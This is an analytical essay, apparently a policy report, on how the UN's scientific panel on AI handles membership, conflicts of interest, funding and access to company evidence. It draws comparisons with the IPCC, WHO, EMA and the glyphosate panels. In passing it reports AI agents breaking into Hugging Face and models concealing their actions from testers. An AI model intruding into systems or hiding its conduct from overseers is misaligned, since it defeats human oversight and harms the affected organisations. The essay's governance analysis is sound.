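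Two institutions, Princeton and ETH Zürich, have reached the limit on affiliations, with two members each. No AI company has, and nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Together, the caps on nationality and affiliation prevent a Secretary-General from picking 20 Americans from ten companies and leaving geographic balance to the other 20 seats. Revision 4, which capped only affiliations, would in principle have allowed this.

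The limit of two members per nationality can exclude people with useful expertise. Once two Americans are on the list, a third cannot join, even one who has spent years testing unreleased models. The Panel can recover some of that knowledge by consulting outsiders, which the resolution permits "informally". The limit still seems justified, because a panel dominated by Americans would have had a harder time persuading countries left out of earlier AI initiatives that it spoke for them too.

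### Ukraine's abstention and the single vote

Ukraine abstained in February because of the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate cited the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and a possible conflict of interest. The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov. His biography describes him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a narrower role than managing the bank, and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The concern is still serious, because it is difficult to act in a purely personal capacity while working for a company that one's government controls. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, is also close to a government, as he chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

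The Assembly held a single vote on all 40 names. Ukraine objected only to Neznamov, but it could not vote against him without also rejecting the other 39. It abstained, and the tally records its abstention the same way as Tunisia's. Mexico's delegate regretted that the Assembly had voted on the whole list at all.

Forty separate votes would probably have been worse than a single vote on the whole list. The list includes an Israeli, an Iranian and a Russian, and a majority could have rejected any of them for reasons unrelated to AI. A single vote protects experts from governments hostile to their own, but it leaves no way to deal with a valid objection to one person. To fix this without voting on individuals, the UN could publish the names a month ahead, rather than the eight days governments had in February. It could then accept written objections about conflicts of interest only, and have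 the Secretary-General answer them before the Assembly meets.

### Nominees or applicants

The dispute over Neznamov also shows that governments still nominated candidates alongside the open call. The list included people from both routes, and the UN has not said how many members came through each.

A ministry is more likely to read the work of a scientist it nominated, but it may also prefer to nominate somebody who won't embarrass it. An open call can find people whom no government would name, but it favours those who hear about it, write good English and have an employer willing to spare them. Using both methods is defensible as long as outsiders can see how each member was chosen, but at present they mostly can't see this.

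### Forty people, seven subjects, no salary

If each of the 40 members joins one of the seven working groups, the groups will average fewer than six people. That is few for a subject as broad as "security, systems and environmental implications", which ranges from software flaws to water use. A larger panel would have wider expertise but take longer to agree. The 20 experts proposed in the March draft would have agreed faster, but with only about three people per subject.

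The Panel could not include a national of every UN member state and remain a workable size. Its present members have 37 nationalities, so 156 member states have no national on it. The EU's scientific panel covers fewer countries, so it can set a minimum number of experts per country as well as a maximum. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its 60 members must include at least one and no more than three experts from each EU country and each European Free Trade Association country in the European Economic Area. The minimum reserves about half the seats by nationality before candidates' qualifications are compared.

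Regional balance can reduce a panel's expertise on some questions. For example, the people best able to judge whether a new model conceals its actions from its testers are concentrated in a few cities. For other questions, the expertise is spread out. A panel drawn from the leading laboratories might never have noticed the dangerous mistranslations into Tigrinya.

The same goes for disciplines. Technical specialists can check a company's claims about its model, which a lawyer or a teacher usually cannot, and a group made up mostly of them suits the Safety Report's narrow subject. The UN AI Panel must also cover schools, courts and labour markets. Even the ICC, which wanted more scientists from companies, asked for people who understand the indirect effects of AI. Given the gaps in the present list, adding a labour economist and a lawyer at the next selection would help the panel more than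 adding two more computer science professors.

The Panel's 40 members receive no salary from it, although each has promised to take a substantial part in its meetings, drafting and reviewing. Volunteers cost the UN little and keep their research jobs, so their knowledge stays current and they don't depend on the UN for a living. Article 19 and its co-signatories thought that unpaid service would discourage experts from joining unless the Panel was truly independent. According to AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, unpaid service is likely to be hardest on scientists in poorer countries whose institutions are already short of money. The resolution invites donors to pay for members' travel, but this funding does not cover the weeks they spend writing.

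Meta in effect pays for the weeks Nickel spends on Panel work. Makerere University in Uganda pays for those of Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who runs its AI centre and has far less institutional support. Employing full-time experts would remove that inequality, but they would know less about the newest systems after a few years away from research, and the UN told the Panel to manage within existing resources. It would be cheaper to compensate home institutions that can't afford to donate a member's time. Paying $30,000 a year for each of 15 members, for example, would cost $450,000 a year.

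## Conflicts of interest, funding and the secretariat

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to. For example, when Meta pays for the weeks its employee spends on the UN AI Panel, the Panel gets free labour, but the employee has a conflict of interest. Outside interests can reach an expert body through its members, the donors who fund it, and the staff who run it and help write its reports.

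An expert body can respond to a member's conflict of interest by disclosure, recusal or exclusion. Suppose a panel's report has a chapter comparing the safety practices of several AI companies, and one of its authors owns shares in one of the companies. If the author only discloses the shares, readers can discount what the author wrote, provided they know which parts those were. Recusal removes the author from that chapter, while exclusion removes the author from the whole report, including unrelated chapters. The usual safeguard against donor influence is a pooled fund, which all donors pay into and no donor can use to commission a particular study. For staff who help with the writing, the usual safeguard is to have them answer to the experts rather than to an office with its own policies.

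### What members of the UN AI Panel disclose

The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the Panel to give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" with their nomination, and members to keep the information up to date. The duty covers financial, professional and personal interests. But the Assembly did not specify who should examine the disclosures, how to act on them, or whether anyone outside the UN may see them. It was stricter about gifts to the Panel, which donors are to make "public in the interest of full transparency".

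In *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on his blog, Kahl (2026) writes that the UN assessed the declarations of interest before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. If so, outsiders still can't tell which members agreed to recuse themselves, or from what. The UN's page of members lists their jobs and prizes but not their declarations.

Members' main jobs do not show all their ties to companies. Seven of the 40 members work mainly for companies, and Oweke counts four at big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. At least three members with university or institute posts also helped to found businesses: Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI) and Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions). There is nothing wrong with that, and their biographies mention it. A reader would also want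 to know whether these founders still own shares in the businesses, and which companies, if any, fund the other professors' research.

An expert's ties to an AI company can lead to severity as well as leniency. For example, an employee of Google DeepMind or Meta who assesses an accident at OpenAI has an incentive to be severe because the companies compete.

The EU is more open than the UN about its experts' interests. Its AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and their declarations of interests to be public. Bengio sits on both the EU and UN panels, so EU law entitles the public to see interests that the UN holds but does not publish.

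In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that its members are "experts on mission", a UN legal status, and that each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The status also gives them immunity from lawsuits over what they write in the role, in countries that have joined the UN's convention on immunities. These protections help if a ministry or an employer tries to dictate a finding, but they do little about conflicts of interest, because a researcher employed by Meta may favour the company without being told to.

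### Donors and the UN's budget

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources at a time when the UN was running out of money. In February 2026 a reporter asked how the UN, which might run out of money by July, could support a panel due to report that month. Guterres replied, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", since the purpose was of global interest.

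In the *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It writes that without their contributions the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The secretariat does not give the amounts or separate money from help in kind, so readers cannot tell a short staff loan from a large grant.

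The IPCC has had a pooled trust fund since 1989. Governments pay into it, agree on its budget, and can see in the accounts what each one gave. Pooling weakens the link between individual donors and particular findings, but the fund can still depend heavily on one donor. The United States, long the largest contributor, stopped paying in 2017, and other governments had to make up the shortfall.

The UN could instead fund the Panel from its regular budget, as it does for UNSCEAR, so that the Panel would not depend on donors. But the United States owes the largest share of that budget, and it voted against the Panel's membership. For a body in this position, a pool of many modest donations with published amounts is probably safer than a few national donations or regular budget funding. The Panel should not need a very large pool, since its members are unpaid.

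### Who runs the secretariat

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN bodies were competing for shrinking donor funds, lobbying governments to expand their own mandates at other bodies' expense, and giving advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore intended to limit the UN's role to administration and logistics. They were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and asked for support from across the UN system.

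Governments did not want ODET in charge, but the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat. The *Preliminary Report* lists 21 secretariat staff. Nine, including Gill, come from ODET, three from the United Nations University, and nine, called rapporteurs, from five other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. ODET's staff handle coordination, logistics, communications and fundraising for the Panel.

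The three staff from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. They report to the Panel on content and language, and to the university only on administrative matters. This separation is sensible, but the footnote describing it does not cover the nine rapporteurs. Their agencies have their own AI programmes and might welcome findings that justify them.

It does not extend to communications either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release that went further than the September brief it announced, lists ODET staff as the media contacts and states that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work. That may well be true, but a press release still determines much of what the public hears about the science. The Panel could have its Co-Chairs approve every press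 release, if they don't already.

The International AI Safety Report separated its writers from officials differently, which created another conflict. Its writers had to answer to Bengio, the chair, and not to the British government. According to Kahl, the government announced in April 2025 that Mila, the institute Bengio founded, would receive a £720,000 contract with no competing bids. Officials prepared the conflicts assessment that British procurement law requires. A member of the House of Lords later asked the government to publish the assessment, or at least a summary, and a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

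### The Umeå criticism

A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Their argument relies mostly on missing information: the size of the donations, any conditions attached to them, and the members' declarations. They also observe that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They argue that readers can't tell whether this emphasis reflects a considered judgement or the choice of members without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics. They say that this is "not evidence of capture" and that they do not doubt the members' integrity.

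They make five recommendations, the first three to the Panel and the last two to governments and the UN Secretariat:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and replies to outside experts.
3. Present competing scientific views where there is no consensus, and indicate how strong the evidence is for each.
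4. Publish all members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.
5. Pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced funds, and separate its scientific work from a secretariat that sits inside an office with its own policy mandate.

Tucker and colleagues had said it was unclear whether governments filter the Panel's text. The UN's public account states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. It also says that members must disclose their interests, but does not explain why the declarations are not public. When three of the five researchers returned to the subject in October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their objections.

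The fourth recommendation is the strongest, because it would cost little and the UN already has the information. The second is harder to accept in full, because members from countries that punish dissent would speak less freely if they expected a published record of who said what. A summary without names would avoid most of that danger.

The article also shows how easy disclosure can be. Without weakening its argument, it discloses in two short notes at the end that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

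### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is a limited concession, because the Assembly expected some candidates to have conflicts and required them to declare them. The UN could acknowledge a conflict without admitting that it had overlooked the conflict or that the conflict had altered a finding.

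It is easy to confuse three claims: that a Panel member has a tie, that somebody concealed it, and that it affected what the Panel wrote. Journalists can often establish the first two from company records and grant databases. The third needs other evidence, such as a draft that was softened after a member with a tie intervened, or a conclusion that independent experts reject after reading the same material.

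In the September brief, the Panel traced the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices, so the brief is not obviously lenient towards companies. An expert's ties could also bias them towards alarm, because some early backers of the leading AI companies also fund much of the research on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, for example, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and has spent far more on AI safety research.

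The World Health Organization faced a similar charge after the 2009 flu pandemic. Journalists found that three scientists who had helped with its earlier pandemic flu guidance had received money from makers of flu drugs, and that the WHO had not published those ties. An independent review in 2011 criticised the WHO's secrecy but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its decisions. By then many people had already concluded that they had, and publishing the ties at the start would have damaged the WHO much less.

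The best data on how conflicts of interest affect expert committees come from drug regulation. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the committees that advised the US drug regulator between 2001 and 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Removing the votes of conflicted members would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug under review, but it would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. So the ties probably mattered a little, and the committees were large enough that the effect did not change the outcome. Those committees voted on single drugs, though, and the same method cannot measure how conflicts affect a report that 40 people write together.

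Bengio's other ties are open but complicated. He advises the Alignment Project, a research fund of the UK AI Security Institute that had £27 million and 60 projects by February 2026. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. In an answer reported by Kahl, the government said that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not say what interests the advisers had declared or whether any had stood aside. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio.

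LawZero is trying to build AI systems that do not act as agents with goals of their own. The Panel's finding that current training methods can produce agents with unwanted goals therefore supports the case for LawZero's work. Bengio held that view before he founded LawZero, and presumably founded it for that reason. The tie should still be declared publicly so that readers can weigh it.

### How health and climate bodies handle interests

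For its first 22 years the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy. In early 2010 critics exposed an error about Himalayan glaciers in its latest report and accused its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from advice to companies. Auditors found no personal gain, but the IPCC had no rules for judging the accusation. Pachauri and then UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the Council recommended a rigorous policy for everyone from the chair to the authors and technical staff. Governments adopted one in May 2011 and agreed that November on how to apply it.

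The IPCC's conflict of interest policy defines a conflict as an interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Holding a strong opinion does not count if the expert gains nothing from it. Prospective authors fill in a form, and the leaders of their working group examine it before appointing them. If they find a conflict, the prospective author must resolve it or withdraw. The IPCC can make an exception for someone with a unique contribution, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

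An episode from the same month shows why disclosure may not be enough. In May 2011 the IPCC opened a press release by claiming that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from the most optimistic of 164 scenarios. One of that scenario's creators worked for Greenpeace and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The IPCC had listed his employer, but it would have done better to have someone else assess the scenario.

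The WHO asks its experts to declare their interests from the past four years, including investments, research grants and public statements. Its staff then decide whether each expert may take part fully, in part or not at all. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable register. Before each meeting, its staff compare the declarations with the medicines on the agenda, and the minutes record who had to step aside. Most past interests stop counting after three years, but anyone who led a medicine's development can never evaluate it.

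| Body | Who examines the declarations | What the public sees | Can a current employee of an affected company take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Leaders of the working group, for authors | Authors' employers; conflicts only when the panel makes an exception | Yes, if the leaders accept it. An economist from Saudi Arabia's state oil company helped to lead a chapter of the 2022 report on cutting emissions |
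| WHO | WHO staff | Names and biographies before many meetings; relevant interests in the report | Normally only to supply information |
| EMA | EMA staff | Every expert's declaration | Not as a committee member, but may answer questions as an "expert witness" |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office | Members' declarations | No |
| UN AI Panel | The UN, before nomination | Employers, in the biographies | Yes |

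### The cost of excluding people with industry ties

The InterAcademy Council later became part of the InterAcademy Partnership, a larger federation of academies that is less strict with its own study panels than the Council was with the IPCC. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* concludes that rigid rules are impossible, because the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts and may bring insight the panel needs. The Partnership's leaders decide case by case and rely on the academy that nominates a candidate. That academy works through a checklist, with questions such as whether the candidate's employer could profit from the conclusions, but does not submit it. The candidate signs a short statement that there are no unacceptable conflicts. The process therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the nominating academy, which chose the candidate and has an incentive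 to find any conflict acceptable.

The argument about competence applies strongly to AI. Excluding company employees from the UN AI Panel would remove seven people, including Nickel of Meta, one of the panel's few alignment specialists, and the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, who knows how AI tools perform there. The ban would cover the most visible ties to industry but not necessarily the strongest, because it would still allow professors whose laboratories run on company grants. Oweke notes that industry pays for much of AI research.

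The EMA can be strict about conflicts of interest because it judges one medicine at a time, and Europe has plenty of doctors who have never worked for that medicine's maker. The Panel's annual report covers the whole industry, so a Google employee who stepped aside from everything that affected Google could work on little of it. Published declarations and mixed writing teams, in which company employees are never a majority, would suit the annual report better than rules as strict as the EMA's.

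A thematic brief on an accident at one named company is much more like a drug evaluation, so the Panel could borrow the idea of the expert witness. Employees and shareholders of that company and its direct competitors would answer the writers' questions but take no part in drafting the brief or reaching its conclusions.

The Panel could adopt both rules without going back to the General Assembly, because the resolution lets the Panel's leaders set its procedures. But those leaders would be writing rules about their own interests, whereas the IPCC's rules came from governments. Putting two or three outside lawyers on the committee that applies the rules would make the rules easier to trust.

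## Getting evidence that AI companies hold

An impartial panel still needs evidence to assess. Climate scientists seldom have to ask companies for it, because public agencies run most of the satellites, weather stations and ocean buoys, and a sceptical government can measure carbon dioxide for itself. Oil companies did hold relevant research. Exxon's scientists privately forecast global warming with good accuracy from the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023. Publishing those forecasts might have changed the politics, but the IPCC did not need Exxon's files to reach its findings.

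An unreleased AI model, by contrast, usually exists only on computers that its developer controls. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The Panel says that without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It has no power to demand evidence such as results from models due for release in a few months, the tests a developer ran before a release, and logs of incidents too minor to be announced publicly.

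Even legislators can find it hard to tell what companies must disclose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the British parliament's science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

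### Six sources of evidence

The table runs from the weakest source to the strongest, judged by how much a company can keep from the experts.

| Source | What experts can check | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The methods, and the result itself if the model is public | Any study it prefers not to publish |
| Company reports | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence given | The data behind the summaries |
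| Voluntary briefings | Answers to follow-up questions | Anything it declines to answer or nobody thinks to ask |
| Tests by national institutes | How the model behaves, at first hand | The model itself, and how staff use it internally |
| Confidential access under agreed terms | Internal records, against staff interviews and public statements | Whatever the terms exempt, and often the right to publish the evidence |
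| A legal duty to supply data | Everything the law covers, with penalties for false answers | Whatever the law leaves out |

For the general public, the order is nearly reversed, because anyone can check a published paper but few people can check a finding based on confidential records.

Outside researchers can publish excellent work on a released model, but they usually study it through the same interface that paying customers use. The Panel describes a promising kind of lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Outsiders can test it on closed models only if the developer gives them deeper access.

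Company reports include evidence that outsiders don't have, but they mostly summarise it. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risks from AI automating its own research were low. METR (2026) did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey that Anthropic cited had a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A panel with only the public text could have spotted the survey's weaknesses but could not have judged the tests and monitoring.

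Briefings let experts ask questions, but the company still decides how to answer them. In its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could then edit the summary, although METR approved the final wording. METR called the result preliminary, which seems right.

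A national institute can test how a model behaves if it has access to the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British institute. Yet in a written answer of 3 December, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister said that the UK AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both statements can be true, because testing is voluntary and a company can submit one model but not the next.

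A law can require companies to hand over evidence, but the evidence normally goes to a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, rather than to the UN AI Panel. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, and exempts those reports from public records requests. The UN AI Panel would gain from such laws only if legislators let regulators share what they collect, at least as totals with company names removed.

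### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest recent example of confidential access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. If each model helps to build the next, governments have less time to react to each one.

Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, computing power by type of training, benchmark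 scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of their evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but was substantially uncertain about this.

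The unreleased models mattered to this conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. A panel limited to public sources could have missed the change.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic also dropped a planned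 check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. This may be more worrying than the redactions, because METR at least saw the redacted evidence.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate only slightly under two, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning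 threshold. The public statement was defensible, but an expert body that repeated it would still have misled governments about how close the threshold was.

The terms of access are improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The November assessment, which began in August, had looser terms. Fixed categories are better because the company has to fit each redaction into one of them, though "model architecture" could cover a lot.

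Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. A week later, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December.

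Byrne's distinction is sound, but the UN AI Panel would have trouble using it because Anthropic redacts to keep secrets from competitors, and the Panel includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta. The Panel could instead send three or four members with no industry ties, under a confidentiality agreement, or put precise questions to an evaluator that already has access. For example, METR could say whether the redacted evidence supported a higher or lower figure than the public evidence did, without revealing much about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic would probably still have to agree.

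Relying on a single evaluator is risky because it may have conflicts of interest. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, and one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. If two evaluators studied the same records separately and agreed, the Panel could be more confident in their conclusion, even if it never saw the records.

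### Glyphosate: two panels and two sets of evidence

For decades, pesticide experts have had to decide whether to use company studies that the public can't read. The best-known dispute was over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), convened 17 experts who classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a panel that the WHO runs with the UN's food agency, found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet".

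| | IARC, 2015 | JMPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer under some circumstances? | Is it likely to cause cancer at the doses people get from food? |
| Evidence allowed | Published studies and public government documents | The same, plus unpublished company studies |
| Findings in people | Limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer | Some evidence of a link, but none in the only large study that followed people over time |
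| Findings in animals | Sufficient evidence that it causes cancer | No cancer in rats; possible in mice at very high doses |
| Damage to genes | Strong evidence | Unlikely at the doses in food |

IARC assessed hazard, meaning whether something can do harm at all, while the JMPR assessed risk, meaning how likely the harm is at a given exposure. Glyphosate could therefore cause cancer in a farm worker who sprays it every week and still be safe in bread. The WHO pointed out that the two conclusions are compatible.

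The different questions explain only part of the disagreement. The European Food Safety Authority also assessed the hazard, in November 2015, and found glyphosate unlikely to be carcinogenic. It had access to unpublished company studies and concentrated on the pure chemical, whereas IARC also gave weight to tests of the commercial mixtures that farmers spray.

IARC defends its rule by saying that any scientist can then check its reasoning. It could still use some company research, because regulators had described some studies by Monsanto and other manufacturers in public documents. IARC's evidence included tumours from two of these studies, both in mice. Helmut Greim and colleagues had also published a summary of 14 long-term animal studies, most of them by companies, but IARC's experts set several aside because the summary gave too little detail to evaluate them.

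The JMPR argues in its defence that the full reports contain what such summaries omit, down to the results for individual animals. Companies follow standard test methods under rules that let inspectors audit the laboratory, so their studies are often larger and better documented than university studies. The JMPR publishes its own account of each study, but readers can't check that account against the original unless the company releases the full report.

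Charles Benbrook, an American agricultural economist, showed in 2019 how much the choice of evidence can matter. He compared the studies of genetic damage that IARC had listed with those that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used. Of the company-commissioned studies in the American list, 99% found no damage. About 70% of IARC's mostly peer-reviewed studies did find some. Companies may have designed tests that were unlikely to find harm, but journals also prefer positive results, and the two groups of studies often tested different products at different doses. (Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, so his count has a provenance too.)

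Both rules had drawbacks. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's experts, knew of unpublished data from a large study of American pesticide users that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Reuters reported in 2017 that, according to Blair's testimony, the data would have lowered the group's estimate of the risk. The rule requiring publication excluded the data, although they came from government scientists and not from a company. Publication also doesn't prove that research is independent. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped to write it without credit.

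The EU has since changed the rules for regulators rather than choosing between these two. After its General Court ordered the food authority in 2019 to release company studies of glyphosate, a new law made such studies public early in each assessment. Since March 2021, companies must also notify the authority when they commission a study, so they can't hide an unfavourable one. An AI regulator could copy the second requirement by having developers register their main safety tests before running them. The register would show which tests a company never reported, without disclosing anything about how the model works.

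The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Pesticide companies send it their studies because they want international limits for residues in food, which make it easier to sell crops abroad. The UN AI Panel lacks this advantage because AI developers gain nothing comparable by sharing their files with the UN.

### Using evidence from the companies under assessment

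In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues accused the UN AI Panel of inconsistency. They wrote that the Panel warns about developers testing their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They argue that the Panel can't give this warning and rely on this evidence "without stating how it corrects for it".

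The critics do not quite demand that the Panel exclude such evidence. That would go too far, because a panel that refused everything from developers would know almost nothing about the newest models. Their two examples also only partly support the objection. The Panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some tests itself and collects the results of others, and the doubling time matches METR's published estimates. Neither organisation is a developer, although both need access to developers' models.

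Experts can criticise a source and still learn from it. METR accepted Anthropic's data but rejected the February report's argument, and it checked the August report against the private version. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could compare the accounts of two companies with different interests. Some statements are also more credible because they embarrass the company that makes them, as OpenAI's admission about its agents did. This is less true of statements about capabilities, because a company that admits its models are improving alarmingly fast is also advertising them.

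This reply justifies using the evidence, but METR could correct for Anthropic's optimism because it had the private version, and the Panel usually has only the public one. For each important figure, the Panel should therefore tell readers who ran the test, whether anyone independent has repeated it, and whether the developer could edit the result. Readers could then distinguish a benchmark score that three outside groups have reproduced from one that appears only in a company's launch announcement. The Panel could also list what it asked companies for and which of them refused. It needs no new powers to ask, and a company might find a published refusal more awkward than a confidential briefing.

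## How an assessment is drafted, reviewed and kept current

A panel's draft has to be checked by people who didn't write it, preferably before the subject has moved on. The two main AI bodies settle disagreements about the text differently. Yoshua Bengio has the final say on the International AI Safety Report, while the forty members of the UN AI Panel must broadly agree, under rules that outsiders haven't seen.

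### The Safety Report: a chair who decides

The UK government wrote the Safety Report's procedures in February 2024 for the first edition, which came out in two versions. Under the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers, appoints senior advisers to guide them, and makes the final decisions on content and wording. The states that attended the Bletchley summit nominated a separate advisory panel, which had to meet at least twice for each report.

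If one of these nominees thinks a draft exaggerates, say, the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominee then sees a near-final version and can have an objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's complaint about the interim edition's negative tone was published this way.

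Giving the chair the final say makes for a quick and coherent report, because the chair can end a deadlock. But no one can overrule a chair who is wrong. Printing objections and requiring the names of all contributors to be public both help with this.

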